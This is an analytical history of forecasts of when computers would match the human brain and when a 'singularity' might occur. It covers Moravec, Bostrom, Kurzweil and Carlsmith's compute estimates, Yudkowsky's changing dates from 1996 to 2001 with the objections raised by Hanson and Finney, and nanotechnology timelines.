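In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith reviewed methods of estimating the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than thirty experts. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) measures computing in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which are arithmetic steps on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. This unit can be roughly compared with Moravec's instructions and Kurzweil's calculations, though a single instruction and a single FLOP are different amounts of work.

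Carlsmith gives most weight to counting signals, as Bostrom had done. He takes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that passes through one. His estimate differs from the older ones mainly in how often neurons fire. Bostrom had assumed 100 times a second and Kurzweil 200, but Carlsmith finds 0.1 to 1 most plausible. Putting Carlsmith's rates into Bostrom's formula gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15, much closer to Moravec's lower figure. Carlsmith's own range is wider, from 10^13 to 10^17, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's internal detail a program has to reproduce.

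The retina method has become less certain since Moravec used it. In 1998 he told a critic that the method should cover every relevant mechanism, unless the retina "provides results no one yet suspects". Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina turns out to anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, though they may well use more computation than they need. Carlsmith also finds that the factor for scaling up from the retina to the whole brain could be anything from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares neurons, synapses, mass or energy use. With that range, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and the neural networks give 10^16 to 10^20.

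Carlsmith makes a similar estimate from the visual cortex. An image-recognition network that processes ten pictures a second needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. He then guesses what share of the brain does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to see as well as a person. Depending on these inputs, which he calls "very made-up", the estimate for the whole brain ranges from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

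The two remaining methods avoid modelling what neurons do. The first uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer with that much power could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. This is a firm upper limit for the brain only if the brain works by similar operations, which it may not. The second method compares how fast information moves around in brains and in computers. One such comparison suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and another suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

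Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He was estimating how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. In his analogy, someone who knows that a bridge was built with 100,000 bricks knows that this many are enough, but has learned little about the minimum.

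The main older estimates, from 10^13 to 10^17, all fall inside his range. But the range spans 13.3 doublings, or twenty years if each doubling takes eighteen months. A forecaster who accepted this range in 1998 could not have given a single year for hardware parity, even with perfect knowledge of the computer industry.

### The machines that reached these figures

The table compares the forecasts with the first machines to meet them, or with those that came closest. Supercomputer speeds are measured on arithmetic benchmarks, which machines run faster than most real programs.

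| Forecast | Expected | Machine, year and price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children*: 10^13 for $10 million | before 2010 | Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers, by early 2004, about $6 million | six years early |
| *Mind Children*: 10^13 for $1,000 | by 2030 | Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, 2017, $699 | thirteen years early |
| Bostrom's lower bound: 10^14 in a supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | IBM Blue Gene/L, 2005, part of a $290 million contract for two machines | on time |
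| Moravec in 1998: 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, 2025, $1,999 | about half the figure per dollar |
| Kurzweil: 10^16 in a supercomputer | early 2010s | Japan's K computer, 2011, more than $1 billion | on time |
| Bostrom's upper bound: 10^17 in a supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Summit at Oak Ridge, 2018, about $200 million | on time |
| Kurzweil: 10^16 for $1,000 | 2020, or 2025 | none | missed |

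The supercomputer forecasts were largely accurate, but the first machines to reach 10^13 operations a second cost far more than the Virginia Tech cluster. IBM had agreed to install one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2000 for $85 million, so when a given speed is reached depends on what the buyer will pay. IBM's plans were also too optimistic. Blue Gene/L had attained 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second by October 2005, about a quarter of the figure Bostrom had reported five years earlier.

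Graphics cards make the forecasts about cheap machines harder to judge. They do a lot of arithmetic in parallel, but they can't replace the general-purpose processors whose instructions Moravec counted, and each still needs a computer to run in. But counting the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, cards costing less than $1,000 passed 10^14 operations per second before the RTX 5090 appeared. Moravec's date of "before 2030" looks about right on either count.

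Kurzweil's price forecast was wrong however the operations are counted. According to Carlsmith, a V100, a processor that Nvidia sells for AI work, delivered up to 10^14 FLOP/s in 2020 for about $10,000. Reaching 10^16 took a hundred of them and about a million dollars, a thousand times Kurzweil's price. The slower curve, which reached the target in 2025, was also too steep. Nvidia's own figure for the RTX 5090, the most generous one, is about 3.4 × 10^15 operations a second on four-bit numbers, which works out to a sixth of the target for $1,000. If Carlsmith's 10^15 is the better estimate of the brain, then by the same generous count $1,000 did buy a brain's worth of computing by 2025, but that estimate is a tenth of Kurzweil's target.

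### Whether software follows hardware

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil all knew that a fast computer does nothing without a program, and each argued that the program would come. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) admitted that after thirty years of vastly better computers, human-level performance in most areas seemed "as elusive as ever". Twenty years later he attributed this to the limited computing power available to AI programs. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank as fast as computers improved. From 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs soon began to read print, transcribe speech and drive across country.

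Hanson pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess, vision and speech, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. In the fields they chose instead, progress was limited by a lack of knowledge that someone had to encode, and faster machines would not supply it. Hanson also questioned whose computing power mattered, since if progress depended on how much each researcher had, it would make sense to dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

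Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, the cost of computing halves every year, and AI arrives when each machine reaches 10^8 MIPS, in year 20. If half the researchers leave and their salaries buy faster machines for the rest, AI arrives in year 19. With only ten researchers left, each with a supercomputer, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time. He thereby conceded much of Hanson's point, since trial and error by people is a bottleneck that computing power does not remove. Moravec still thought computing power was "the pacing factor" under the conditions of the time.

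He expected the trial and error to succeed because evolution had produced intelligence through small steps that were each useful on their own. He expected commercial robots to repeat the sequence, with lizard-like abilities by 2010. His dates for AI allow time for this, though not consistently. In one reply to his commentators, he spoke of working towards AI "around 2020". In *Rise of the Robots*, machines with 10^14 instructions a second only start to rival human intelligence by 2050, which implies that the software arrives twenty years or more after the hardware becomes cheap.

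Bostrom drew on neuroscience to argue that if the cortex is a general-purpose learner, programmers need only its initial structure and its learning rules, which he thought might number as few as two or three. Experiments supported this view of the cortex. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, it developed sensitivity to visual features, and people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom made what he called a "wild" guess that scientists would know enough by about 2012. Kurzweil also relied on copying the brain's methods, region by region, and cited working models of parts of the auditory system and the cerebellum as evidence that understanding was keeping up with the data. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later disputed this.

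Neuroscience advanced more slowly than either schedule required. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reports that scientists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *C. elegans* since 1986 but still could not simulate the worm's behavior across a wide range of conditions. He also describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and manipulate every part of it, the methods did not reveal how it processes information.

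AI advanced anyway, using a method Bostrom had discounted. Researchers trained large artificial neural networks with backpropagation, an algorithm he had described as biologically unrealistic and poorly suited to networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Moravec anticipated this better. He had noticed that programs with more computing power learned from examples what programmers had once written by hand, and he predicted that big computers at a factory would do the training and manufacturers would copy the results into many smaller machines.

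But none of the three allowed for training when he predicted the date at which hardware would be powerful enough. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. If a program that runs at 10^14 operations a second took a billion times as much computing to train as it uses in one second, a machine that had just reached Moravec's figure would need 32 years to train it. Training it in one year would require a machine 32 times as powerful, which is five more doublings, or seven and a half years at eighteen months each.

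## Eliezer Yudkowsky's dates, 1996 to 2001

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil mainly tried to predict when computer hardware would match the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what would happen to the curve of hardware progress afterwards, once the researchers improving computers were programs running on them. He concluded that the curve would go vertical within three or four years, so for him the date of brain-equivalent hardware nearly determined the date of the singularity. Between 1996 and 2001 he gave at least four different years: 2035 and 2021 for the hardware, and 2025 and 2008 for the singularity itself.

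### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky made this argument in "Staring into the Singularity", an essay in which dates were a side issue. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced the essay on 18 November 1996 as an attempt to make clear how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. The argument about computers also attracted attention. In a debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

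*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the opening, which reaches its conclusion by rewording one sentence twice. It starts with the claim that computing speed doubles every two years. Because the doubling comes from people's work, this becomes every two years *of work*. If AIs do the work, it becomes every two *subjective* years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them. An AI on a computer twice as fast gets through two subjective years in one calendar year.

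When AIs first match human researchers, then, they need two years to double the speed of computers. On the new machines they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to a finite total:

**2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years**

Infinitely many doublings fit into those four years, most of them at the very end. The first ten make computers about a thousand times faster and take up all but the last day and a half. If the first doubling takes a time T, the whole series takes 2T. The timing doesn't depend on spending on AI, unlike in Solomonoff's model.

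The four years start when computers match the brain, and Yudkowsky changed his date for that. The copy of the essay that Hanson quoted in September 1998 gives "around 2035". The text that Papworth quoted in 2005 gives 2021, calculated from then-current computing speeds, the then-current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. Adding four years puts the singularity in 2025. This text opens with the same question as *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, the version dated May 2001 (Yudkowsky, 2001).

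### The message of November 1996

Yudkowsky had already published the year 2025, with its arithmetic. Ten days after announcing the essay, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, sent a six-line summary to a technologist who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. According to the summary, computers then performed 10^12 operations a second, the brain was thought to need 10^17, and computing power doubled every eighteen months. The calculation runs as follows:

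1. The brain is ahead by a factor of 10^17 ÷ 10^12 = 100,000, which is 16.6 doublings.
2. At eighteen months each, these take 25 years, so computers match the brain in late 2021.
3. The runaway takes 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 3 years, and computing power becomes infinite in late 2024.

He rounded this to "approximately 2025" and told his correspondent that human history would end in less than thirty years.

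The same figures would explain the 2021 date in the later text of the essay. The two-year doubling time in the essay's opening would not, because it puts the match in 2030 and the end of the runaway in 2034. A match in 2035 would require both that doubling time and a wider gap, a factor of about half a million.

The hardware forecast was slightly pessimistic. The fastest supercomputers of the time ran at roughly 10^12 operations a second, and the Summit supercomputer reached 10^17 in 2018, three years earlier than forecast. But the message treats a computer with the brain's processing power as equivalent to a human researcher, which allows no time to develop the software after the hardware exists.

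The message also jumps from one such computer to AIs doing the work of a whole industry. A single supercomputer with the power of one brain could at best replace one engineer, but a great many engineers produced the eighteen-month doubling. If replacing them took the equivalent of a thousand brains, the largest computer would need ten more doublings, or fifteen years, before AIs could keep up the old pace alone. The chip industry could shorten the wait by building many machines, but the timeline in the message doesn't include time for that either.

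Directly after the summary, Yudkowsky wrote that these arguments "are actually totally implausible", for two opposite reasons. They were too optimistic because steady doubling can't always continue. Bacteria in a dish also double at regular intervals, but they run out of food and do not outweigh the world in four days. The arguments were also too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think, while a growing intelligence might find a way around whatever was holding it back.

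### Steps that do not speed up

The comparison with bacteria can be made more exact. Improving a chip involves more than thought. Engineers have to run experiments, build and equip factories, and process silicon wafers, and some of that takes as long as it takes, however fast the people in charge can think. Let s be the fraction of the original doubling time T that nothing speeds up. Only the rest is halved at each step, so after n doublings the next one takes:

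**T × (s + (1 − s) ÷ 2ⁿ)**

The term containing 2ⁿ soon shrinks to almost nothing, leaving T × s. Each doubling takes at least that long, so the total time grows without limit and computing power never becomes infinite. With s = 0.1 and T = 1.5 years, the first ten doublings take 4.2 years, compared with 3.0 in the original argument.

| Fraction that cannot be sped up | Ten doublings (a factor of 1,000) | Twenty doublings (a factor of a million) | Eventual doubling time |
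|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 years | 3.0 years | zero |
| 0.1 | 4.2 years | 5.7 years | 1.8 months |
| 0.25 | 6.0 years | 9.8 years | 4.5 months |
| 0.5 | 9.0 years | 16.5 years | 9 months |
| 1 | 15 years | 30 years | 18 months |

Even a small fraction keeps computing power from reaching infinity, but growth remains very fast. With s = 0.1, computing power eventually grows about a hundredfold every year. With s = 0.5, growth is much slower, because the doubling time never falls below half its original value. The essay's vertical curve therefore requires s to be exactly zero, while the weaker claim that AI researchers would greatly speed up progress requires only that s be small.

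Twelve years later Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, returned to the argument and removed the bottlenecks by assumption. He imagined that Intel's engineers, and everyone else on the planet, were uploads, or software copies of people, running on the chips that Intel made. He also gave them robotic hands and sensors that improved as fast as the chips. If y is the subjective time that has passed and t is calendar time, then computing speed is e^y, and:

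**dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)**

This goes to infinity when t reaches the constant C, about 2.2 years after the switch if doublings take eighteen months. The essay's series takes 3 years because its researchers wait for a full doubling before moving to faster computers, whereas these uploads benefit from each small improvement immediately.

Yudkowsky stressed that the scenario was unrealistic and that infinite computation in a finite time is impossible under anything like known physics. He also considered a stall in which chips designed by human engineers would stop improving from 2020 to 2030. Uploads running 64 times as fast as people would still experience a ten-year stall, but it would last only about eight weeks of calendar time. This answers the objection only if faster work can overcome the obstacle. He allowed that the speed of sensors and manipulators might be the limit instead,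 in which case the pace of progress would depend on how quickly they improved.

One comment on the post gives some idea of how large s might be. Yudkowsky had guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the past or future would change the doubling time by only a month or so. Jed, a commenter who had worked at Intel and spent two years in process engineering, disagreed. Engineers found the slow paths in a chip by simulating its physics, and better simulations let them design closer to the limit. Jed estimated that a design cycle would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years in the future.

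But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and developing a new process takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which "wouldn't go faster". Jed therefore assumed, conservatively, that better computers would not speed up that part at all. He was one former employee speculating, and he was discussing faster computers for human engineers, not faster engineers. Still, his account suggests that s is small for designing chips and large for learning to make smaller transistors, which had driven much of the growth Moore described. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known chip-making depended so heavily on physics simulations.

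### Hanson's objections and the replies

Hanson approached the runaway as an economist, trying in the 1998 debate between Finney and colleagues to work out what the essay assumed about growth. He read the essay as assuming that hardware improves at a rate proportional to the computation used to improve it. He was not sure whether this meant the computation of all humanity, including brains, or only that of hardware researchers, but he thought history fitted neither reading. The human population grew for a very long time with no improvement in computer hardware, and its tripling since 1930 had not shortened hardware's doubling time to match. As far as he knew, doubling times had not followed the number of hardware researchers either, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He did not expect the doubling time to halve if the industry hired twice as many researchers the next year.

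These examples concern the number of researchers, while the essay is about their speed. One engineer who thinks a thousand times faster doesn't have to coordinate work the way a thousand engineers do. But Hanson's examples cast doubt on the essay's unstated premise that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, the intervals shrink by a quarter each time instead of a half, and with eighteen-month doublings the runaway lasts six years instead of three. If each takes twice as much work, the researchers' extra speed only offsets the extra work, and computing power keeps doubling every eighteen months with no runaway. So if the industry had needed more and more researchers to keep its doubling time steady, as Hanson suspected, the essay's intervals shrink too fast.

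Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, objected to the essay's description of progress so far as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". He said that engineers already used each chip to design a faster one, and doubted that they could have built the chips of 1998 without the earlier ones. He argued that this feedback had been running for years and had produced ordinary exponential growth, and he did not see why the next stage should be explosive. The reply in the 2008 post is that faster computers do not make the engineers who use them think faster, but would if the engineers ran on them. In the formula, human thought is part of what cannot be sped up today. Replacing human researchers with AIs would remove that part but leave the physical work.

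Hanson also objected to Vinge's claim that faster minds mean faster progress. He wrote that progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that its rate had hardly changed over the last century even though computers had become far faster. Hal Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to make a difference, and that they would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument, but total computing power would then double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for what Vinge described. He also thought that people have always had more ideas than they can put into practice, so their ability to carry ideas out would still limit progress even if they had many more. Doubling every two years is growth of about 41 per cent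 a year, so even Hanson's version would have transformed any ordinary economy.

Yudkowsky replied the same day and conceded most of the mathematics. He wrote that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and that the scenario itself was not plausible. He saw no justification for continuing the eighteen-month doubling forever or for assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. He still thought the scenario was too pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, minds that were better, not just faster. Hanson had already said that nobody could discuss improvements in quality until Yudkowsky explained how they would scale, which Yudkowsky did not do in his reply.

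The 1998 message did contain a new kind of forecast, which depended on Yudkowsky's confidence in himself as a programmer and very little on the hardware curve. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of "a Manhattan Project", he could have an intelligence with superhuman technological and scientific abilities running within five years. With much less power, using a substantial fraction of the internet of 1998, he would probably need ten years, which meant 2008. The singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

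In the same year, Yudkowsky (1998) replied to the objections at greater length in *Singularity Analysis*, which considers a seed AI, a program that starts out less capable than a human but can improve its own design. As the program becomes more intelligent, it can make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent still. If the gains shrink with each round, the process stops, which he called a bottleneck. He expected the main bottleneck to come before human level, when the program could tune its existing parts but did not yet understand its architecture well enough to invent new ones. After that, he expected it to quickly surpass human intelligence.

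Yudkowsky took seriously Max More's suggestion that progress might stop at human level. He noted that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which a universal bottleneck would explain. He countered that people cannot redesign their own brains, so the human case is weak evidence about a program that can redesign itself. If a seed AI did stall at human level, he thought the stall could last at most ten years, but he offered no calculation for that figure.

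In the same document he wrote that a seed AI might need a hundred times the brain's computing power, because the first programs would be so crude, or might need only a tenth. These figures differ by a factor of a thousand, or ten doublings. If computers match the brain in 2021, the larger figure moves the date to 2031 and the smaller one to 2016. Neither the essay nor the 1996 message allows for this uncertainty.

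### Extrapolating the forecasts themselves

In October 1997 Yudkowsky found a way to date the singularity without estimating anything about computers or brains. He called it his oddest method yet. Between 1980 and 1995, he reckoned, the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, so it was coming closer by one year every year. If that continued, forecast and calendar would meet halfway:

**2035 − (year − 1980) = year, so year = 2007.5**

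He rounded this to 2008 and found the argument "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta". He was clearly enjoying himself, but he also called 2008 the most probable date.

Finney quoted the passage in his reply, but his impression was that the singularity always stayed twenty to thirty years away, and that AI had been that far off since the 1950s. He asked for evidence that anyone in 1980 had predicted 2035. Yudkowsky, who had lent out his books, answered from memory that Moravec had calculated the 2035 date in 1980 or perhaps 1984. Finney looked up *Mind Children* and found 2010 for a supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer.

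The method fails once the correction is made, because with only two data points the answer depends entirely on which forecasts are used. If a line is drawn from Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2030 to the 1995 forecast of 2020, the predicted date and the current date meet in 2005. If the line starts from his forecast of 2010 instead, they never meet, because the predicted date gets later by more than a year every year. They also never meet if Finney was right that the date stays a constant distance ahead.

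Finney's explanation was that people can guess fairly well what technology will do in the next ten years but have no real idea beyond twenty, so they predict wonders for twenty to thirty years ahead. The film *2001*, with its lunar bases and its crewed mission to Jupiter, had seemed plausible for the same reason. The dates Yudkowsky gave in 1996 fit the pattern, since 2021 was 25 years away and 2025 was 29, and so does Vinge's "within thirty years". The pattern is a reason to suspect that forecasters chose their inputs, perhaps unconsciously, to produce a comfortable answer, though it does not show that any particular forecast is wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out that 2008 broke the pattern, and Finney replied that few people would agree it was a reasonable prediction.

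Yudkowsky defended his forecast by arguing that the old predictions about space had been "wild optimism", not extrapolations from past progress. Finney gave a counterexample from 1961, when the writer G. Harry Stine extrapolated the highest speed at which people had travelled and found that it should become infinite in 1982. Instead it levelled off. Finney expected computers to follow the same S-curve, as sewing machines had done when their speeds stopped rising. Until such a curve bends, a forecaster cannot tell from past data alone how near the limit is.

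He also argued that chipmakers could not keep shrinking the features on silicon chips, because smaller features meant stronger electric fields unless the voltage fell too, and the chemistry of silicon set a minimum voltage. He predicted "a big wall" within ten years. Yudkowsky dismissed the argument and listed possible successors, including copper circuits, quantum transistors, nanotechnology and parallel processing. Finney replied that copper would help modestly, parallel processing did nothing for the silicon itself, and the more exotic devices were unlikely to be cheap commercial products within a decade. He doubted that computers would manage even five more doublings in price-performance by 2007.

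Finney was right about serial speed, the rate at which a processor carries out one step after another. In the discussion of his 2008 post, Yudkowsky himself remarked that serial speeds had flatlined. But Intel was by then turning to chips with several processors, the parallel approach that Finney had dismissed as irrelevant to his wall, and supercomputers went on to meet the dates that Bostrom and Moravec had set for them. The wall limited total computing power less than it limited the speed of a single processor. The shrinking-intervals argument depends more on single-processor speed, though, because a faster processor makes one researcher think faster, whereas more processors mainly make room for more researchers.

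### From 2025 to 2008

By January 2001 Yudkowsky held to 2008 for other reasons. Jim Fehlinger, a member of the list, had followed the dates with some personal interest. The first he remembered was 2035, when he would be 83. Then came 2025, and now 2008, before he had retired or paid off his mortgage. Yudkowsky advised him to keep paying, because the range still went up to 2020, but said that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. He gave four reasons for the change:

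1. He had once pictured the whole human race connecting its computers to build the seed AI. Now he believed he had worked out how to build it himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers linked to work as one.
2. He had decided that the brain needs so much computing power only because its neurons are slow, and had cut his estimate for human-equivalent intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude.
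3. Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected. So, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of interest in the singularity.
4. He had stopped joking about whether he would ever collect Social Security, and now asked by what date he had to do a thing if he wanted to do it before the singularity.

The lower brain estimate alone could explain the new date of 2008. At eighteen months per doubling, a reduction by a factor of 1,000 removes ten doublings, or 15 years, which moves the date from 2025 to 2010. A factor of 10,000 removes 13.3 doublings, or 20 years, which moves it to 2005.

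Yudkowsky justified the cut by arguing that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain that has to reach a result quickly has time for only a few steps in sequence. It makes up for this by doing an enormous number of operations at each step. A fast processor could reach the same result with a longer sequence and far fewer operations in total. He compared the brain to a spreadsheet on a 200 Hz processor, which would also need massive parallel power to keep up. A gigahertz chip runs through five million cycles in the time a neuron takes to fire once, so the saving could be large for sequential tasks.

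A serial computer can't skip much of the work that a brain does in parallel. The retina, for example, handles a million patches of the image at once, and the computer still has to work through them all. Yudkowsky did not say how he arrived at a reduction of three or four orders of magnitude from 10^17 operations a second. The result, 10^13 to 10^14, happens to match Moravec's two estimates from the retina. Carlsmith's later central figure of 10^15 is also well below 10^17, though for a different reason. A lower estimate was therefore reasonable, but the size of Yudkowsky's reduction was a guess.

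The lower estimate also made the forecast easier to test. Virginia Tech's Macintosh cluster, which had reached 10^13 operations a second by early 2004, was much like the machine Yudkowsky had in mind. If his figure was right, enough hardware for a human-level mind existed four years before his date of 2008, but nobody had a program to run on it. The estimate may have been too low, or the software may have been the obstacle, but either way the reasoning behind the date had failed.

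Samantha Atkins wrote the next day asking for project plans, funding and peer review, and Yudkowsky's answers show how much his date depended on a project that did not yet exist. He said that he *thought* he knew how to build a seed AI, not that he had written it down. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* dates to July 2000, still needed tax-exempt status, money, engineers, and a design detailed enough for them to start on. His date left about seven years for all of this and for building the AI itself. He said he was not making a career out of the 200 Hz argument, any more than he had out of "the 10^17 ops/sec @ 2025 estimate", but had a responsibility to pick the best argument available and make his best guess from it, peer-reviewed or not.

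That is a sensible attitude for someone who has to act, but it means the dates he gave in 1996 and 2001 do not measure quite the same thing. In 1996 he asked when a curve would reach a certain height. By 2001 he was also asking when he needed to be ready, and someone planning for a deadline has good reason to assume an early one. His published dates also remained inconsistent. The text of "Staring into the Singularity" that Papworth found in October 2005 still gave 2021 as the year computers would match the brain, a year after the end of the range Yudkowsky had given Fehlinger.

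### The disavowal

Yudkowsky was already criticising the essay in September 1998, when he wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) that he had "got large chunks of it wrong". He meant its optimism more than its dates. In 1996 he had been sure that superintelligent beings would be ethical and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. Two years later he still expected them to be ethical, but no longer believed that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms.

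Yudkowsky later rejected the method itself. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he called Moore's law "a red herring" and wrote that he did not think anyone could use it to predict when AI would arrive. He was agnostic about how long the law would continue, since he did not believe that AI depended on it. On his personal website, he describes everything he produced in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete", which covers every date he gave between 1996 and 2001. He also writes that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law". He suggests that readers forget the word "singularity" and think instead of Good's intelligence explosion, which he says only should come very soon "on a historical scale".

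## Dates for molecular nanotechnology and what they did to singularity dates

Yudkowsky moved his singularity date from 2025 to 2008 partly because nanotechnology had progressed much faster than he expected. Other forecasters also tied their dates to nanotechnology. Most of them expected the first molecular assembler between about 2010 and 2025, and many thought nanotechnology would provide brain-equivalent hardware sooner than computing trends implied.

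### Denser computers and machines that copy themselves

Forecasters linked assemblers to the singularity in two ways, the first being how densely assemblers could pack computing power. In *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (MIT Technology Review, 1997), Ralph Merkle, by then a leading advocate of molecular nanotechnology, expected a computer the size of a sugar cube to carry out 10^18 instructions a second, a billion times as many as a desktop computer of the time. That is thirty doublings, or 45 years of progress at eighteen months each. The computer's speed would also be ten times the highest of the main estimates for the brain, and 10,000 times Moravec's estimate of 10^14. If such computers came soon after the first assembler, the disagreements about the brain that could move other forecasts by twenty years would hardly matter.

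The second link was cost. Merkle noted that potatoes contain intricate molecular machinery but sell for less than a dollar a pound, because potatoes make more potatoes. An assembler that copied itself would be cheap for the same reason, and so would its products. Mike Treder ran the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a nonprofit founded in December 2002 to prepare policy for molecular manufacturing. In *A Time to Prepare* (2005), he wrote that a self-contained molecular factory could build networked computers for everyone in the world for less than a million dollars.

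Self-copying would also remove a delay that Yudkowsky left out of his 1996 timeline, the roughly fifteen years between the first computer with the power of a brain and computing power equal to a thousand brains. Merkle wanted an assembler to copy itself in about a day. At that rate, the number of assemblers would grow a thousandfold in ten days, as long as there were enough raw materials and energy.

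If a forecaster bases a singularity date on whichever hardware date comes first, the computing curve's or the assembler's, expecting assemblers much too early makes the singularity date too early as well. Expecting them much too late may do no harm, because the computing curve still supplies a date.

The Extropy Institute's FAQ shows how far nanotechnology could bring forward a singularity date. Its computing arithmetic gives 2029 for the hardware. In their answer on nanotechnology, Krieger and colleagues write that assemblers and their products could be available in as little as ten years, though the writer's personal guess is 20 or 25. Counted from 1998, the date of the FAQ's computer figures, that means 2008, or 2018 to 2023. The FAQ does not combine the two answers, but computers millions of times denser would more than close its 50,000-fold gap, so by its own figures the hardware could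 arrive 6 to 21 years before 2029.

### What Bostrom thought nanotechnology could not do alone

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's singularity, Bostrom considered what assemblers would achieve without the right software. He thought superintelligence and mature molecular manufacturing were the two most important technologies in prospect. He left open which would come first, but believed either would lead to the other fairly soon.

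Bostrom thought a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and that assemblers, if they came first, would make hardware beyond the human level easy to build. Researchers could then try to produce a mind with neural networks and genetic algorithms, or they could upload outstanding human brains and run them faster. He suspected the first approach might succeed within a few years, but saw no way to be sure. If the software proved very hard to develop, uploads might become the first superintelligences. If uploading failed too, the singularity would be delayed.

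Bostrom did not think that nanotechnology alone would be a singularity. Progress would be very fast by the standards of 1998, but people would still have to design every complex machine and medical instrument they wanted assemblers to make, and he expected those design problems to be huge. He thought superintelligence might produce a singularity even without nanotechnology, though it would lack some of the most radical possibilities, such as turning the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

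Other writers thought nanotechnology could trigger the singularity by itself. *Paths to the Singularity*, a post on the SL4 list, includes it among several technologies that could each do so. Clark (1999), in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, told the Extropians that nobody could tell which would come first, and that "either would do". But Clark expected uploading to be straightforward once nanotechnology existed, and he counted a mind a billion times faster than his own as transhuman. His singularity therefore also begins with superhuman minds. He and Bostrom differed mainly in how sure they were that such minds would soon follow nanotechnology, which is the old question of the software lag.

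In *>H: The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) described, with some humour, how he would like 8 January 2008 to go. At nine in the morning a seed AI gets past its last bottleneck, at ten it uses a small basement laboratory to make an assembler, and by two in the afternoon the singularity has happened. Taken literally, this requires the laboratory to finish its physical work within an hour, and faster thinking does not shorten that kind of work.

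### When forecasters expected assemblers

Drexler was reluctant to give dates. When Al Gore asked him at a 1992 Senate hearing how far off molecular nanotechnology was, he answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would get past a series of challenges. Still, people asked him so often that he had a stock reply that fifteen years would not be surprising for major applications, which meant about 2007.

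Drexler soon settled on a later year. In a 1993 forecast for *Wired*, recorded by Elon University, he predicted that trends in miniaturisation would lead to devices of molecular size "around 2015", small enough for a million supercomputers to fit in a pocket. He gave 2015 again when *Wired* published experts' dates for nanotechnology in 1995.

Merkle wrote that the scientifically correct answer to when molecular manufacturing would arrive was "I don't know", but he used trends in computing to estimate a date. He thought lithography, the method of making chips by using light to draw circuits on silicon, would reach fundamental limits in about a decade. For computers to keep improving "on schedule", someone would have to develop molecular manufacturing by about 2010 or 2020. He added that extrapolation was philosophically debatable and that no law prevented the schedule from slipping.

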